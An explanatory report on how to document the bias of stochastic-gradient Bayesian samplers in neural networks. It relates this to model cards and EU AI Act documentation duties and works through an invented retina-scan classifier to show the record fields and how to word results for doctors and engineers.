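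Machine-learning developers document their models with model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) describes nine sections, including intended use, metrics and decision thresholds, and training data. None is specifically for a sampler's bias, which would fit best under evaluation or limitations. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating model cards automatically, cites a large 2024 survey in which those sections were often missing or incomplete. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that developers' performance claims often differ from what others find when they use the model.

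*PAC Studio Machine Learning* (2026) presents software for analysing spectra from a nuclear-physics technique, and its documentation comes closer to what a sampler needs. Each model has a card that records whether its uncertainty is calibrated, the range of its training data and its known failure modes. The software can then warn a user whose request falls outside that range.

Some documentation will become a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for high-risk systems, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed them. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products that already fall under EU safety legislation. A retina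 classifier sold as a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Its duties may also be lighter, because the European Commission must decide which requirements to relax for some of these products, as FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's online copy, requires instructions for use that state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that could change it. Where applicable, the instructions must help users interpret the output. The Commission's copy of *Annex IV* requires the technical file that auditors see to include the main design choices and their assumptions, any trade-offs, signed test reports, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system. Neither text mentions uncertainty estimates or approximate posteriors. But a sampler's step size is a design choice that trades accuracy for speed, so its effects would fit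 in the technical file and the practical consequences in the instructions for use.

No reporting format for biased samplers seems to exist, and the closest work is on measuring the error. *A Targeted Accuracy Diagnostic for Variational Approximations* (2023) proposes starting many short, exact chains from an approximate posterior and measuring how much a reported quantity changes as they run, which gives a lower limit on the error. This could work for stored SGLD networks if the network is small enough for full-data gradients, although short chains would not find regions that the sampler had missed. *Grand Challenges in Bayesian Computation* (2024), based on a survey of researchers, lists judging whether an approximation is fit for use among the field's main open problems. It adds that a poor approximation to the posterior may still be reliable for a specific purpose. A record of a sampler's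 bias should therefore list the purposes for which its samples are reliable.

### The record, field by field

The first field describes the target, meaning the prior, the likelihood, the temperature and any data augmentation, including how many observations each augmented example counts as. It should also describe how the sampler's actual distribution differs from that target. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that an approximate algorithm can be regarded as an exact algorithm for an approximate model. Seen this way, SGLD in the Gaussian example samples exactly from a distribution with variance 1.67, and a reader needs both that number and the intended variance of 1.

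The next part of the documentation lists the sampler and its settings, including the step size, minibatch size, number of chains, starting points, and numbers of samples discarded and kept. It also lists the settings that failed. Sommer and Rügamer urge researchers to share failures as well as tuning advice, because stochastic gradient samplers are so sensitive to their settings. An auditor can also use the failures to judge how close the chosen step size is to one that fails. Kruschke recommends publishing the random seeds and, for long computations, the chain itself, which would take up 36 gigabytes for the ResNet-18.

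The central fields give the size and sign of the error from each of the four sources, and the check used to estimate it. Relative error is a good measure. Robnik and colleagues use it for the variances of the weights, but a hospital never sees the weights, so it would be more useful to report the relative error in a quantity the hospital uses, such as the variance of the predicted probability across the sampled networks. If a check reveals only the direction of an error, or only its minimum size, the record should include that limitation. An entry can also be "unknown".

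The four entries should stay separate. The JCGM's method of combining components applies to the uncertainty that remains after correction and treats each component as equally likely to be positive or negative, but sampler errors have known signs. A single net figure would also hide errors that cancel.

The record then states which outputs a user may rely on. Ranking, average probabilities and tails need separate entries because the same bias affects them differently. If a sampler inflated the variance of every scan's prediction by the same factor, the scans' ranking by variance would not change. Now suppose a sampler makes the variance of a Gaussian quantity 25% too large. The share of samples more than half a true standard deviation above the mean rises only from 30.9% to 32.7%, but the share more than 2.33 true standard deviations above it almost doubles, from 1% to 1.9%. Tails also need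 more samples, and Sommer and Rügamer note that the best samples for estimating them may differ from the best ones for estimating averages.

The last two fields describe the test data and the changes that call for new tests. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle, and an engineer can use the list of changes to see when earlier results are no longer evidence of consistent performance. Where possible, software should check the list automatically, as PAC Studio does with its training ranges.

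### An invented example

The classifier in this example is invented, and so are all its numbers. It separates benign from diseased retina scans, and a team trained it on 40,000 scans from two hospitals that use the same type of camera.

| Field | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Target | Gaussian prior with variance 1 for each weight; temperature 1; random left–right flips, with each scan counting once |
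| Sampler | SGLD, no Metropolis test, constant step size, minibatches of 256 |
| Chains | 8, each from a separately trained network; 100 networks kept from each |
| Failed settings | At twice the step size, two of the eight chains diverged |
| Discretisation bias | Too small to detect, probably below 15% (half-step test and larger minibatches) |
| Gradient-noise bias | Variance too large by about 20% (minibatches of 512) |
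| Exploration error | Variance too small by at least 5% on familiar scans and at least 30% on scans from another camera (chains twice as long); effect of regions that no chain entered: unknown |
| Altered target | Flips reduce the variance by about 10% (run without flips) |
| Random error | A new run changes a scan's probability by 0.02 on average |
| Ranking of cases | Usable on familiar scans: 4% errors overall, 1% in the half with the lowest uncertainty |
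| Average probabilities | Usable on familiar scans: of 400 test scans with a 90–95% chance of being benign, 368 were benign |
| Tails | Not usable |
| Test data | 5,000 labelled scans from the same two hospitals; 200 unlabelled scans from another camera, for the exploration check only |
| Changes that call for new tests | New camera or hospital; retraining; new step size or minibatch size; fewer stored networks; a marked change in the share of diseased scans |

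The percentages for the four errors refer to the variance of the predicted probability across networks, averaged over scans. Halving the step size and running the chains for twice as many steps reduced this variance from 0.0100, its value at the chosen settings, to 0.0090. By the half-step test, the asymptotic bias is about twice that drop, or 0.0020, so the variance without it would be about 0.0080. Doubling the minibatch size reduced the variance from 0.0100 to 0.0091, so gradient noise accounts for about 0.0018 of the bias, or 22% of 0.0080. The remaining 0.0002 is from discretisation.

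If each measured variance has a random error of 2%, the estimates of the gradient-noise bias and the discretisation bias each have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. This is why the table gives "about 20%" for the first and only an upper limit for the second.

The exploration entries come from doubling the chain length at the original step size. The variance rose by 5% on familiar scans and by 40% on scans from the other camera. The chains were evidently still spreading in directions that the training data barely constrain, and even the longer chains may have stopped too soon. The engineer therefore should not use disagreement among the classifier's samples to detect unfamiliar scans, although it ranks familiar ones well.

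### What to tell the doctor

Suppose that the classifier's average output for a scan is 0.93 in favour of "benign". A screen that displays "the posterior probability is 0.93" misleads the doctor. The phrase suggests that 0.93 follows from a stated prior and the data by Bayes' rule, when the sampler drew from a different distribution. It also leaves out that another run might have given 0.91 or 0.95, and nothing in it tells the doctor how often such scans turn out to be benign. An accurate version would be:

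"The average prediction from 800 sampled networks is a 93% chance that this scan is benign. Of 400 test scans with similar scores, 92% were benign. All the test scans came from two hospitals with the same type of camera."

The longer text takes a few seconds more to read, and a doctor who sees hundreds of scans will soon stop reading the last sentence. The software itself should check the camera type, and show a warning instead of the probability when a scan comes from another type. *Recital 74* of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to communicate performance metrics in a way that is "free of misunderstandings or misleading statements", which would be hard to reconcile with putting the word "posterior" on a doctor's screen.

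The engineer needs a different message about the same scan. The model gives a 7% chance of disease, so the scan would not go to a doctor under the earlier 9% rule. But 8% of the 400 similar test scans were diseased, and from a sample of that size the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%, so the tests cannot show which side of the threshold such scans belong on. A cautious engineer could refer every scan above 5%. This puts the safety margin in the threshold, where others can see and change it, and leaves the probability as the best estimate. The JCGM makes the same distinction when it warns against confusing an evaluation of uncertainty with a safety limit.

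### Whether the record is worth keeping

A recorded bias such as "about 20%" can suggest more precision than anyone has, because it rests on one dataset and on an extrapolation that may fail when the bias is large. This is a good reason to round heavily. The JCGM recommends at most two significant digits for an uncertainty, and notes that even the standard deviation of a mean based on 30 observations is itself uncertain by about 13%. It also says that distinguishing a 95% interval from a 94% one is pointless in most cases, and that 99% intervals are especially hard to justify because so little is usually known about the tails.

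Still, the objection does not justify leaving the entries out. A reader who finds no entry for bias will probably assume there is none, which is a more precise claim than "about 20%". The greater danger is that readers will focus on the errors with numbers and overlook the one without. The exploration entry will usually be only a lower limit, and it may well be the largest error of the four. Putting it first in the record would reduce this risk.

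Calibration results alone are nearly enough for the doctor, and the suggested message consists mostly of a calibration result. They are also enough for an engineer whose system never changes and whose patients always resemble the test data, but few systems stay that way. If the engineer later resamples the network with larger minibatches, calibration can get worse even though the sampler has improved, as in the earlier example of two errors that cancel. The engineer could work out why from the record, but not from calibration results alone.

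Calibration tests also need labels, which a hospital does not have when a new camera arrives. The team in the invented example had no diagnoses for its 200 scans from the other camera. It could still double the length of the chains, compare the networks' disagreement before and after, and learn that the disagreement on those scans was far too small.
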